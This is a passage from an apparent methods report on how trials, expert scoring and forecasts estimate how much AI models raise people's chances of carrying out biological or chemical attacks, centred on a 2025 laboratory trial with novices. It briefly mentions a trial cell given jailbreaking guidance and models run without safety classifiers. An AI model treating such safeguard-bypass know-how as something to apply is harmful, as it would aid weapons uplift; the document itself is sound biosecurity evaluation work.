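| Amazon and Nemesys Insights, 2026 | 527 | Pre-release model | Blinded experts | Material uplift in the radiological domain only |

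### Expert scoring is a form of elicitation

An expert who scores a plan that nobody will carry out is estimating how well it would work. In expert surveys, similar people answer similar questions. Random assignment still makes the two arms comparable, and the trial records what participants actually wrote. But the difference in quality between the two arms' plans, in points or percentages, is an expert estimate.

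The RAND scorers even followed a standard elicitation procedure, a version of the Delphi method that closely resembles the IDEA procedure risk modellers use. They first scored the plans separately. Then they met, and for each plan, whoever gave the lowest score explained it, followed by whoever gave the highest. After a discussion, everyone scored again. The discussion lowered scores by more than 0.50 points on average, over twice the gap between the cells with AI and those without.

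The jailbreaking cell finished late, so only four experts scored its plan, and they never held the discussion. If its score of 5.24 had dropped by the average amount after discussion, it would have fallen below the 5.11 that another cell with AI received after its own discussion. The jailbreaking cell may therefore have ranked first among the 15 cells because of the scoring procedure.

Different kinds of expert can also disagree widely about the same plans. In the Amazon study, technical experts put the average chance that an AI-assisted biological plan would deliver its weapon at 7%, while operational experts put it at 25%. For mass casualties, the figures were 2.6% and 19.6%. The researchers compared the lower mass-casualty figure with a 4% threshold based on records of past plots, and the plans fell below it. The average of the two panels, about 11%, would have been well above it. For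 the radiological plans, the two groups nearly agreed on the chance of delivery, at 23% and 25%.

Some scoring errors cancel out when a modeller compares the arms. If every scorer is one point too harsh, both arms lose a point and the difference stays the same. But the ratio changes. If the arms scored 2 and 1, they should have scored 3 and 2, so the gain should be 1.5-fold instead of twofold. If scorers give each real improvement twice the points it should get, the difference doubles.

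Scoring errors that favour one arm are worse. AI models tend to write long, orderly text, and scorers may reward this even if the plan is no more likely to work. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from the AI arm were about 38 words longer on average, and that step-by-step lists were 22 percentage points more common. OpenAI suspects that the gain in completeness it measured may partly reflect how much people wrote down, because someone working from the internet may find a detail and not record it. Scorers who don't know which arm a plan came from can still see its writing style.

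Agreement between an expert survey and a plan-scoring trial is weaker confirmation than it appears, because both can share the same error. If virologists generally overrate the importance of a good written protocol, their survey estimates of uplift will be too high, and as scorers they will give too much credit to the better protocols from the AI arm. A rubric that specifies critical failures reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since experts decided which failures were critical and nobody tried the protocols out.

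Companies also publish expert estimates of uplift. In another exercise with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had teams of two spend 16 hours designing a defence against a crop disease. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. At eight hours a day, that average implies a 36-fold speed-up. No team did the work without AI, so the speed-up depends on the graders' opinion of how long that would have taken.

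The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model, relies on experts even more. Anthropic asked them to rate the model's help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two chemists gave it a 3, about level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. The median rating is 3 and the mean is 2. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but objected that the conclusion depended too much on the subjective judgement of a few people, possibly fewer than ten.

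### Why a ratio of scores is not an uplift ratio

A plan that scores 2 out of 10 has twice the score of one that gets 1, but both may be certain to fail. In that case the higher score adds nothing to the chance of success, and a modeller who enters "twofold uplift" is counting a risk that doesn't exist. The ratio can also understate uplift. An improvement from 8 to 9 is a ratio of only 1.125, but it could matter a great deal if the missing point was for the one step that would have made the whole plan fail.

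The ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 is hard for a modeller to use. It could come from average scores of 10% and 25%, or of 38% and 96%. Even a modeller who knew both scores would need to know how often a plan with a given score works, which no trial has measured.

The critical failures in the Mythos Preview trial are closer to what a modeller needs, because a single one makes a protocol fail. If we assume for simplicity that all 18 possible failures are equally likely and independent, and that people make m of them on average, the chance of a protocol with none is (1 − m/18)^18. That chance is about 0.03% for people using Opus 4.6, who averaged 6.6 failures, and about 0.7% for people using Mythos Preview, who averaged 4.3. The same result can therefore be described as a one-third drop in failures, a 27-fold rise in the chance of a protocol with none, or a rise of less than one percentage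 point in that chance.

In the trial itself, none of the 12 people with Mythos Preview wrote a protocol free of critical failures, and the best protocol had two. With no successes in 12 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. That rate covers only writing a sound protocol, and Anthropic stresses that carrying one out remains difficult even for experts.

Answer keys can distort ratios in a different way. In the virology test that Zhang and colleagues used, each question consists of several statements, and a participant gets credit only for picking out all the correct ones. If every question had five statements, someone who judged each statement correctly 55% of the time would get about 5% of the questions right, and someone who did so 77% of the time would get about 27% right. These are close to the novices' actual scores without and with AI. A 1.4-fold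 improvement in judging statements would therefore raise the score more than fivefold. All-or-nothing marking may be realistic for a procedure in which every step has to be right, but a modeller shouldn't apply the resulting ratio to a single step.

### Safeguards and comparison tools

The benefit formula requires p1, the success rate with an unprotected system. If a trial leaves on a safeguard that removes a share e of the uplift, it measures only (1 − e) × (p1 − p0). Suppose an unprotected model adds ten percentage points to the success rate and its safeguard removes 80% of that uplift. The trial will measure an uplift of two points. A modeller who enters those two points as p1 − p0 and then applies the 80% will calculate that the safeguard prevents 1.6 points of uplift, when it actually prevents eight.

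In the RAND trial, Mouton and colleagues gave the cells some guidance on jailbreaking, but one of the two chatbots still refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. The trial's result is therefore weak evidence about how much the same chatbots would have helped without safeguards.

OpenAI's trial doesn't reliably measure how much the safeguards reduced uplift. The experts used a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions and gained 0.88 points, while the students used the ordinary version and gained 0.25, about 70% less. But the experts also knew more biology and may have asked better questions, and both gains are too uncertain to divide one by the other. A fair test would randomly assign people with the same background to the two versions.

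Safeguards matter less to a trial's results if they rarely block participants. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants in the AI arm showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. But these participants were answering test questions, and the safeguards might well have blocked more requests for help with an attack. The Amazon study doesn't state whether its pre-release model had safeguards on, so a modeller can't tell whether it measured uplift with or without them.

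p0 also depends on which tools the control arm can use. Zhang and colleagues made control participants avoid even the AI summaries in search results, and Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. These baselines help track how much AI as a whole has changed. But a company that wants to value its own safeguard has to consider what attackers would use if its model refused to help them. If a rival's unprotected model is nearly as good, p0 should be the success rate with that model, and the safeguard prevents much less harm than a trial against the internet alone would suggest.

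## How to read a trial carried out in a laboratory

In a laboratory trial, participants do the physical work and researchers test what they produce. The result is a success rate rather than a score that someone has to interpret. But these trials are slow and can only use harmless tasks, and if few participants succeed, there is little data for comparing the groups.

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the 2025 trial that Hong and colleagues report. Earlier that year, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. It was unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into working experiments.

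### How the trial worked

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August, a total of 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, production of a harmless virus, and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the core sequence.

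Staff told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find a procedure, learn to use the equipment and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The control arm had the internet, with AI tools blocked on the devices and the network. The AI arm also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before the random assignment, so a difference in training can't explain a difference in results.

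The models ran without safety classifiers, but Hong and colleagues don't mention removing the models' training to refuse dangerous requests. That probably mattered little, because questions about ordinary laboratory work are unlikely to trigger refusals. The trial therefore comes close to measuring a system without safeguards, at least for harmless tasks.

Participants knew which arm they were in, but the people who assessed their work did not. Two coordinators collected samples under code names and mixed the two arms' samples before testing. This blinding is stronger than in a written-task trial because the assessors examined cells rather than text whose style could reveal the arm, and because instruments did most of the measuring.

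Active Site publicly registered the main outcome before the trial began. The trial had five tasks and several ways to count success, so without registration the researchers could have picked whichever comparison looked best. They registered the detailed analysis plan after the trial had started, but before the analysts knew who was in which arm. They also made two late changes: they lowered the success threshold for virus production fivefold and switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers of successes. Because the analysts were still blinded, they couldn't have chosen either change to favour one arm.

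The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, which might prefer a finding of low uplift. It had a representative on the advisory board and gave input on parts of the design, but had no authority over the design. The blinding and early registration also limit how far a funder's preference could have affected the result.

### What the trial found

| Task | Control arm | AI arm | Uplift difference | 95% confidence interval |
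|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 4.2 points | −8.6 to 16.9 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 13.6 points | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | −2.8 points | −14.9 to 9.2 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 6.3 points | −5.2 to 17.8 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 3.8 points | −5.6 to 13.4 |
| Whole core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | −9.9 to 6.9 |

The last row is the registered main outcome. Four people in the AI arm and five in the control arm achieved it, for an uplift ratio of 0.79. All the rates count the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, which keeps the two arms as comparable as random assignment made them.

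The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the sequence. Only nine people in total finished it, so one or two lucky participants can change the result, as Active Site points out. If two more people in the AI arm had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.2.

Cell culture gives the clearest sign that AI helped. Half of the AI arm had succeeded by day 31, and half of the control arm by day 45. The difference in final success rates, 13.6 percentage points, just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, of whom 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without (P = 0.025). But the researchers tested four tasks separately, in addition to the main outcome, without correcting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the four tests were independent, the chance of at least one false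 positive would be about 19%. The cell-culture result is good evidence of some help with one skill, but it doesn't show that AI would raise the success rate of a whole attack by 13.6 points.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model allows for differences in participants' skill and assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so it moves a noisy result on one task towards the average. It gives the ratio of 1.42 mentioned earlier for a typical task, and an 86% probability that AI helps at all.

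For the core sequence, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is higher than the raw 0.79 because the model uses everyone's successes at the separate tasks, not only those of the nine people who finished all three. That makes better use of the data, but the estimate then depends on the assumption that the tasks have something in common, since it is influenced by results on micropipetting and RNA quantification, which are not part of the core sequence.

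The model's estimate of the uplift ratio for the sequence of three tasks is less than half the figure of almost 2.9 that comes from cubing 1.42. The gap arises partly because cubing is valid only if the tasks are independent, and people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at the others.

A safeguard's estimated value depends on whether the raw or the pooled result is used. The pooled ratio of 1.32, applied to the control arm's 6.6%, implies an uplift of about 2.1 percentage points. With the other inputs from the earlier example, the safeguard would be worth about $840 million a year, compared with nothing under the raw result.

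People in the AI arm also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm completed each step except the last one in cloning. (Active Site's own summary gives the count as 16 of 17 steps, not 21 of 22.) In another statistical model, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

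"Twenty-one out of 22" is less conclusive than it sounds because participants must pass each step to reach the next, so an early lead can carry over into every later step. Some early steps also required very little. In the cloning task, the AI arm submitted its first request for materials sooner than the control arm, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. For a safeguard model, getting further matters only if it eventually leads to more completed attacks, and in eight weeks it didn't clearly do so.

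### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

The test of the main outcome gave a P value of 0.759, and the confidence interval for the difference runs up to 6.9 points, so the trial is consistent with both zero uplift and a moderate benefit.

The effects a trial can detect depend on its size and on how many people succeed. Because so few people succeeded in this trial, it had only a 36% chance, as mentioned earlier, of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A doubling would mean a success rate of about 12.3%, compared with 6.6% in the control arm. In the example above, that difference of almost six points would make the safeguard worth about $2.3 billion a year. By the planners' method, a trial would need roughly 440 people per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting it. The planners calculated about 75 per arm because they assumed success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%.

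A laboratory trial replaces expert judgement about the result, but its planners still rely on expert judgement to decide how many people to recruit. Here, the planning figures came from expert advice and pilot tests. The planners expected 58.5% of the control arm to succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did. Because they overestimated how many novices would succeed, they made the trial too small. Parry and colleagues' forecasters also overestimated how many would complete the sequence.

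The planners were also wrong about where AI would help. They expected the smallest gain in cell culture, from 53% to 58%, and the largest in cloning, from 58.5% to 85.5%. Cell culture had the largest measured gain, and cloning was the only task on which the AI arm did worse. The intervals are wide enough that the true order could be different, but the 27-point gain they expected in cloning is far above the top of the measured interval for that task, which is about nine points.

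A trial with low power can still rule out large effects. The planners expected AI to add 21.6 percentage points to the success rate for the core sequence, about three times the upper limit of the interval. A modeller can use the trial to reject uplift of that size for these novices, AI models and tasks, but not to tell whether the uplift is zero or five points.

### Two pilots with the opposite problem

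So few people succeeded in the 2025 trial that its result was imprecise. Two much smaller trials had the opposite problem, because many people could complete the tasks without AI.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology. They tried to get bacteria to produce a protein, a task that takes about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Each person could make two attempts.

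| Measure of success | AI arm | Control arm | Uplift ratio | Uplift difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 | 40 points |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 | 20 points |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 | 20 points |

All three measures favour AI, but they come from the same ten people. Even the largest gap, three successes against one, would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if AI had no effect. The ratio of 3 is also the easiest figure to misapply, because someone planning an attack could try again after a failure.

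Biologists helped participants who got stuck. If the control arm got stuck more often, it also received more help, and the second attempts would understate the uplift. The help also means the control arm's success rate isn't a true baseline for someone working alone with the internet.

The Los Alamos researchers recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control arm can finish, because a trial can't show uplift if most people succeed without AI. The core sequence in the 2025 trial was that hard, but almost nobody in the AI arm could finish it either. A task that is nearly impossible without AI is useful for detecting a large effect, but measuring a small one requires either a task of medium difficulty or far more participants.

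Anthropic ran an even smaller trial in 2024, with eight people doing basic laboratory work. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the trial found no evidence of uplift, but that everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is hard to put into words) may be less of an obstacle than many people think. In the larger trial, which Anthropic co-sponsored, 55% of the control arm succeeded at cell culture without a teacher or AI, which fits this view. Neither result shows that novices can do harder work, and AI has little room to help when the control arm nearly always succeeds.

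### What the trial left out

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the 2025 trial, writes in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects in the real world.

Unlike an attacker, participants didn't have to obtain their own materials. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting everything needed, with or without AI. The pooled estimate of 2.1 percentage points for the core sequence then shrinks to about 0.4, while the ratio stays the same. Real uplift, measured as a difference, is therefore probably smaller than in the trial, unless AI also makes it much easier to obtain materials, which the trial did not test.

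Setting up a laboratory is another obstacle, but it is unclear whether it raises or lowers the uplift from AI. It lowers success in both arms, and it involves a lot of planning and choosing equipment, which may suit AI better than bench work does. But AI can be unreliable about equipment. In early sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had none.

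The trial also kept the steps partly separate. Someone who failed at cloning could still attempt virus production with materials the organisers supplied. In a real project, a mistake at one stage can ruin the next, so fewer people would succeed, with or without AI. The effect on uplift is unclear, because AI might help a novice trace a failure to its cause, or it might give bad early advice that ruins weeks of later work.

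Users trained to get good answers from AI would probably gain more than the participants did, since skill at using AI helps only people who have access to it. The training lasted only four hours, and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, and take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But their estimate is too imprecise to settle the question, since it is compatible with heavier use either more than doubling the odds of success or lowering them.

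It is unclear whether AI would help users trained in biology more or less than it helps novices. Trained users can ask better questions and catch more of AI's mistakes, but they also succeed more often without it. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, points to a largely unexplored case in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and trained staff or an automated laboratory carries it out. Uplift could be larger in that case because the novice's lack of practical skill would matter much less.

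More time could also raise or lower uplift. The AI arm was further along when the trial ended, so a few more weeks might have turned its lead into more finished sequences, but the control arm would have kept learning too. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision and can learn to carry out a procedure reliably in weeks to months, but that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. These are expert judgements, not trial results. If they are right, an attacker with a year to practise could learn many of the basics without AI. AI would then add less to the chance of eventual success, unless it also helped diagnose unfamiliar failures.

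Better AI models would probably make uplift larger. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reanalyses the trial's transcripts and attributes part of the low success to wrong advice that newer models no longer give.

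## Forecasts of a laboratory trial set against its result

In August 2025, while the laboratory trial was running, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of the trial's outcome. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of the novices in each arm would finish the core sequence.

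The median respondent expected 12% of the control arm (about nine people) and 27% of the AI arm (about 21 people) to finish. Five people in the control arm and four in the AI arm finished.

The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% without AI and 16% with it. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, gave 30% and 40%. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. In an essay for METR, Righetti calls the ability of novices "previously a major point of disagreement", and the groups' medians for people without AI did range from 8% to 30%.

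### Rates, differences and ratios

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.33 |
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 points | 2.15 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The size of the forecasting error depends on which columns a modeller compares. The calculations below combine the forecasters' medians with the trial's counts and don't come from either study.

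If each person in the AI arm had a 27% chance of finishing, four or fewer of the 77 would succeed in about one in a million trials. The superforecasters' estimate of 16% fits the result better, but a count that low would still occur in only about one in 300 trials.

The median forecast of 12% for the control arm may have been right. Five of the 76 people in that arm finished, and at a true rate of 12%, five or fewer would finish in about 9% of trials. The superforecasters' 8% corresponds to six successes, one more than occurred. Only the virologists were clearly wrong about this arm, since at their forecast of 30%, a count that low would occur about once in two million trials. The sample as a whole was therefore clearly wrong only about novices with AI, while the virologists overestimated novices both with and without it.

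These odds are too harsh because they treat each forecast as certain, although the respondents gave ranges as well as best guesses. A forecaster could, for example, have a best guess of 26% for the AI arm but see a 90% chance that the true rate lay between 6% and 58%. (This matches a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 5, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a percentage.) That forecaster should expect four or fewer successes about 6% of the time, not once in a million trials. The result would still count against the forecast, but far less heavily. However, a range that wide would have been little help to anyone setting a number.

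The forecasts were also inaccurate on the uplift difference, which is a necessary input to a safeguard model. The median forecasts imply a difference of 15 percentage points, while the trial's 95% confidence interval runs from −9.9 to 6.9 (a simpler formula gives roughly −9 to +6). The virologists' 10 points and the superforecasters' 8 are also outside the interval, the latter by only about one point. The superforecasters' figure would fall inside a wider range based on the pooled analysis, whose upper limit for the core sequence is a ratio of 2.35, or almost nine extra points when applied to the control arm's 6.6%.

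The safeguard in the earlier example is worth $6 billion a year if the difference is 15 points, compared with $840 million under the pooled estimate.

The forecasts look much more accurate when expressed as ratios. The median forecasts imply an uplift ratio of 2.25, which lies inside both the raw interval for the core sequence (0.24 to 2.62) and the pooled interval (0.69 to 2.35). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* expresses some confidence that AI did not have a large effect, but the range it gives includes a doubling.

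A forecast can fail one test at one in a million and pass another on the same data because the ratio of two rates can be right even when both rates are too high. True rates of 4% in the control arm and 9% in the AI arm, for example, would have the same ratio as the forecast, 2.25. At those rates, the control arm would have at least five successes about 19% of the time, and the AI arm would have at most four about 17% of the time. Both would happen together only about 3% of the time, so a ratio of 2.25 is possible but not likely. The trial had only nine successes, which made its interval so wide that almost any moderate forecast would have passed.

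Which group forecast best depends on the scale. Superforecasters were more accurate than virologists on the success rates and slightly more accurate on the difference. But the virologists' forecasts imply a ratio of 1.33, which is almost identical to the pooled estimate for the core sequence (1.32) and the closest in the table to the pooled estimate for a typical task (1.42). Their forecasts were several times too high in both arms, and much of that error cancels when one is divided by the other.

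A modeller who used the virologists' estimated difference of 10 points would value the safeguard in the example at $4 billion a year. Applying their ratio instead to the success rate that the trial measured without AI gives an uplift of 2.2 points and a value of about $880 million, close to what the pooled analysis gives.

Even so, the virologists may not deserve much credit for their ratio, because it is a ratio of median forecasts, which can differ from the median of their individual ratios. Suppose three virologists forecast that AI will raise the success rate from 10% to 40%, from 30% to 60% and from 35% to 38%. The median forecasts are 30% without AI and 40% with it, a ratio of 1.33. But two of the three virologists expect AI to at least double the success rate, and the median of the three individual ratios is 2.

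In the survey, the medians for virologists and biosecurity experts combined were 20% and 40%. These imply a ratio of 2 and a difference of 20 points, which is twice the difference between the virologists' medians alone. Anyone who wants to know what ratio experts believe in should calculate each expert's ratio and then take the median, or ask experts for the ratio directly.

### How much the ranking of forecasters is worth

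Parry and colleagues warn that their groups were small and the differences between them noisy. None of the four comparisons they tested was statistically significant. The closest was between the virologists and everyone else for the AI arm (medians of 40% and 20%, p = 0.065). Between superforecasters and all domain experts, the p-values were 0.239 for the AI arm and 0.727 for the control arm. The t-tests they used compare means, not medians, so a few extreme answers could have hidden a real difference between typical members of each group.

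Parry and colleagues also ran a bootstrap, drawing many random samples from the respondents and recalculating the medians each time. In more than 75% of these samples, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. The researchers call this order robust, which seems a little generous if it could change in up to a quarter of the samples.

Parry and colleagues also scored each respondent on 12 questions about the trial, using a rule that rewards forecasts for being both accurate and precise. The top 15 of the 77 respondents were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If accuracy were unrelated to group, there would be only about a 1.5% chance of having no virologists in the top 15. But Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off of 15 was arbitrary. The questions also all concerned the same trial, so someone who guessed correctly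 that novices would struggle could have scored well on several of them.

The whole comparison depends on a single trial. Seventy-seven people forecast its result, but a bootstrap that resamples those people can't show what would have happened in a different trial. Because few novices finished, anyone inclined to give low numbers did well. The same tendency would have hurt their accuracy in the July 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues, where most respondents expected AI to take longer to pass the virology test than it did.

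The comparison also doesn't yield a factor for correcting other expert estimates. The median forecast for the AI arm was about five times the observed success rate, but four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 13%, so the forecast may have been anywhere from two to 13 times too high. Even a precise factor would apply only to novices using mid-2025 models for eight weeks in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. The same experts may be better or worse at forecasting how a trained biologist would perform, or a terrorist group's chance of obtaining a pathogen.

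The error may come from a general tendency to expect experiments to show an effect, rather than from a misunderstanding of biology. Hong and colleagues cite research by Stefano DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt on 100 social-science projects, in which forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average.

An expert who was confident that mid-2025 AI would add 15 percentage points to these novices' success rate was wrong, and a safeguard model that used that figure for similar people and tasks would have greatly overvalued the safeguard. Although this is only one comparison, it shows that years of laboratory experience don't guarantee a good estimate of how many beginners will succeed. Modellers have some reason to give superforecasters more weight than virologists on that question, but not enough to ignore the virologists.

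### How respondents revised their estimates of risk

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the trial's result and answered again. They also reconsidered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The downward shift is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 35 people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least as uneven as 26 to nine would occur about 0.6% of the time. But the trial's result may not explain the whole shift, because respondents also saw each other's forecasts. Someone who had answered 5% could have lowered their estimate just because they saw that most people had answered less than 1%. Seeing the other forecasts may also explain why some people raised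 their estimates after learning that AI had helped less than most had expected.

The range of answers also narrowed, and Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that the new information built consensus. But the second survey doesn't separate people who learned from the trial's result from people who moved towards the group's median and may only have been copying one another. A modeller who treats the narrower range as a measure of uncertainty about the risk itself may therefore be overconfident.

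Nearly half of the respondents left their estimate of outbreak risk unchanged, which may have been reasonable. Most of them thought such trials relevant to that risk, since the typical forecast rose when they imagined a later trial with large uplift. But outbreak risk includes skilled attackers and accidental leaks, and a trial with novices provides little information about either. Respondents made much larger cuts to their forecasts of whether novices could complete a virus rescue (recovering infectious virus from genetic material), which is closer to what the trial measured.

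The 15 most accurate forecasters had started lower, with a median of 0.18%, and ended at 0.10%. Six lowered their estimates, eight made no change and one went up. The first survey gives little support for the idea that the people who forecast the trial well also had the best estimates of outbreak risk. Although the accurate group agreed fairly well about what novices could do in a laboratory, a quarter of them put the risk at or below 0.01% and a quarter at or above 0.725%, a more than seventyfold difference.

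### Forecasts for the next trials

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to forecast the results of repeating the trial with newer AI models. After seeing the 2025 result, most lowered their forecasts for the AI arm but still expected progress. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI arm would finish the core sequence in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. The middle half of the answers ran from 6% to 7.5% for 2026 and from 8% to 15% for 2030.

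If the success rate without AI stays at 6.6%, the 2026 forecast implies almost no uplift, and the 2030 forecast implies about 4.4 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.7. The 2026 figure looks too low. The pooled analysis implies a success rate of about 8.7% for people using the models of mid-2025, so the median respondent forecast a lower rate with newer models than the best estimate for the old ones. Respondents seem to have started from the raw 5.2% and added a little for progress. That would be another error, because the 5.2% rests on a count of four people and is a poor estimate of the true rate.

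Later evidence also points to a higher figure. Models from 2026 avoided some of the older models' wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that they also handled badly written questions much better. Novices often write such questions, so they should get some of the benefit even if they are no better at using AI.

In MATS's *Active Site*, a project description for an AI safety fellowship programme, a prospective mentor expects to have data from a new 2026 study of novices, including chat logs and laboratory notebooks. If that study measures the same outcome, it will provide a second check on the forecasters, though perhaps not a very precise one. With 77 people in the AI arm and a true success rate of 7%, anything from one to ten successes would be unsurprising. Twelve or more would occur less than 1% of the time, and would be strong evidence that respondents had gone from overestimating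 AI's help to underestimating it.

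## How to find out why an estimate and a trial disagree

When experts expect AI to add 15 percentage points to a success rate and a trial finds almost nothing, it is better for a modeller to find out why before averaging the two figures. The average would keep half the error if one figure is wrong, and would describe neither quantity if the figures refer to different things. The table lists six common explanations, and more than one can apply. The checks at the top of the table need only published figures, while those at the bottom need the participants' chat logs.

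| Possible explanation | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| The experts and the trial answered different questions | Nobody can turn the expert estimate into a predicted trial result without extra assumptions |
| The trial was too small | The trial's interval contains the expert estimate |
| The experts misjudged how well novices do without AI | The gap shrinks when the modeller applies the experts' ratio to the control arm's real success rate |
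| The experts reasoned from AI's test scores | Their stated reasons cite scores, or their estimates jump when a new score comes out |
| Participants used AI poorly | A skilled user gets a correct answer from the same model where participants got a wrong one |
| The AI systems are out of date | A newer model correctly answers the questions that participants asked |

### Different questions

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what the researchers measured in any AI safety test and what claims that measurement supports. The same questions apply to expert estimates. In the July 2025 survey, experts thought the risk of a major epidemic would be five times as high if AI matched a top team of virologists. The laboratory trial then found an uplift ratio of 0.79. These results don't conflict, because the trial counted novices who finished a laboratory task, and that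 count can't confirm or refute a forecast about epidemics. The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected were about the trial itself, so they do conflict with its result.

Experts can sometimes estimate how uplift in a trial relates to the risk of an outbreak. Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. They therefore expected that much of a large gain in the laboratory would not lead to more outbreaks. If they are right, a fivefold ratio in a trial and a twofold ratio in a risk survey may be consistent, but their estimate of the relationship is an opinion that no trial can check.

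### Chance and the baseline

The 2025 trial's small size doesn't explain why its result fell so far short of the forecasts, although it was too small to measure a modest effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that, even at the control arm's low success rate, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success. If the median forecasts had been right about both arms, a trial of that size would have found a significant difference about 70% of the time.

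A modeller can test how much a wrong baseline matters by keeping the experts' ratio but replacing their estimate of success without AI with the measured rate. The virologists' estimate then nearly matches the pooled analysis, so judging by their median forecasts, they mainly misjudged how well novices do on their own. One plausible reason is that virologists mostly see beginners who have a supervisor. For all 77 respondents, the same substitution cuts the uplift from 15 points to about eight. That is still about four times the pooled estimate, so they must also have overestimated how much AI would help.

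This check is useful even to someone who thinks the trial is weak evidence about uplift. A control arm of 76 people shows what novices can do without AI better than a guess does, and later trials or expert panels can use the same baseline.

### Reasoning from test scores

By the time the trial began, AI was outscoring virologists on questions about their own specialities, so it was natural to expect a large effect in the laboratory. In the essay for METR, Righetti concludes that AI-related biological risk is lower than most experts had thought from test results alone. But median forecasts don't show how the respondents reasoned, so a modeller who commissions estimates should ask for the reasons along with the numbers.

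An accurate test score can still be a poor guide to how much AI helps people. Batalis gives the example of asking someone to name the capital of Laos, then asking again with London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane as options. Many people would fail the first version and pass the second. Similarly, an AI system that can find errors planted in a published protocol may not be able to help someone whose own experiment has failed.

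Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the test questions in technical language that a novice may not know. This may be one reason AI has looked more useful in studies with trained researchers.

Yet in a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using several models of the same generation were about four times as accurate on written tests as they were without AI, so they could get useful answers from these models. But the questions on a test are already written, and a novice working in the laboratory may not realise that there is anything to ask. An expert who bases an estimate on test scores should therefore reduce it for a user who works alone, and reduce it less for one who has a biologist to help.

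### Poor use of AI

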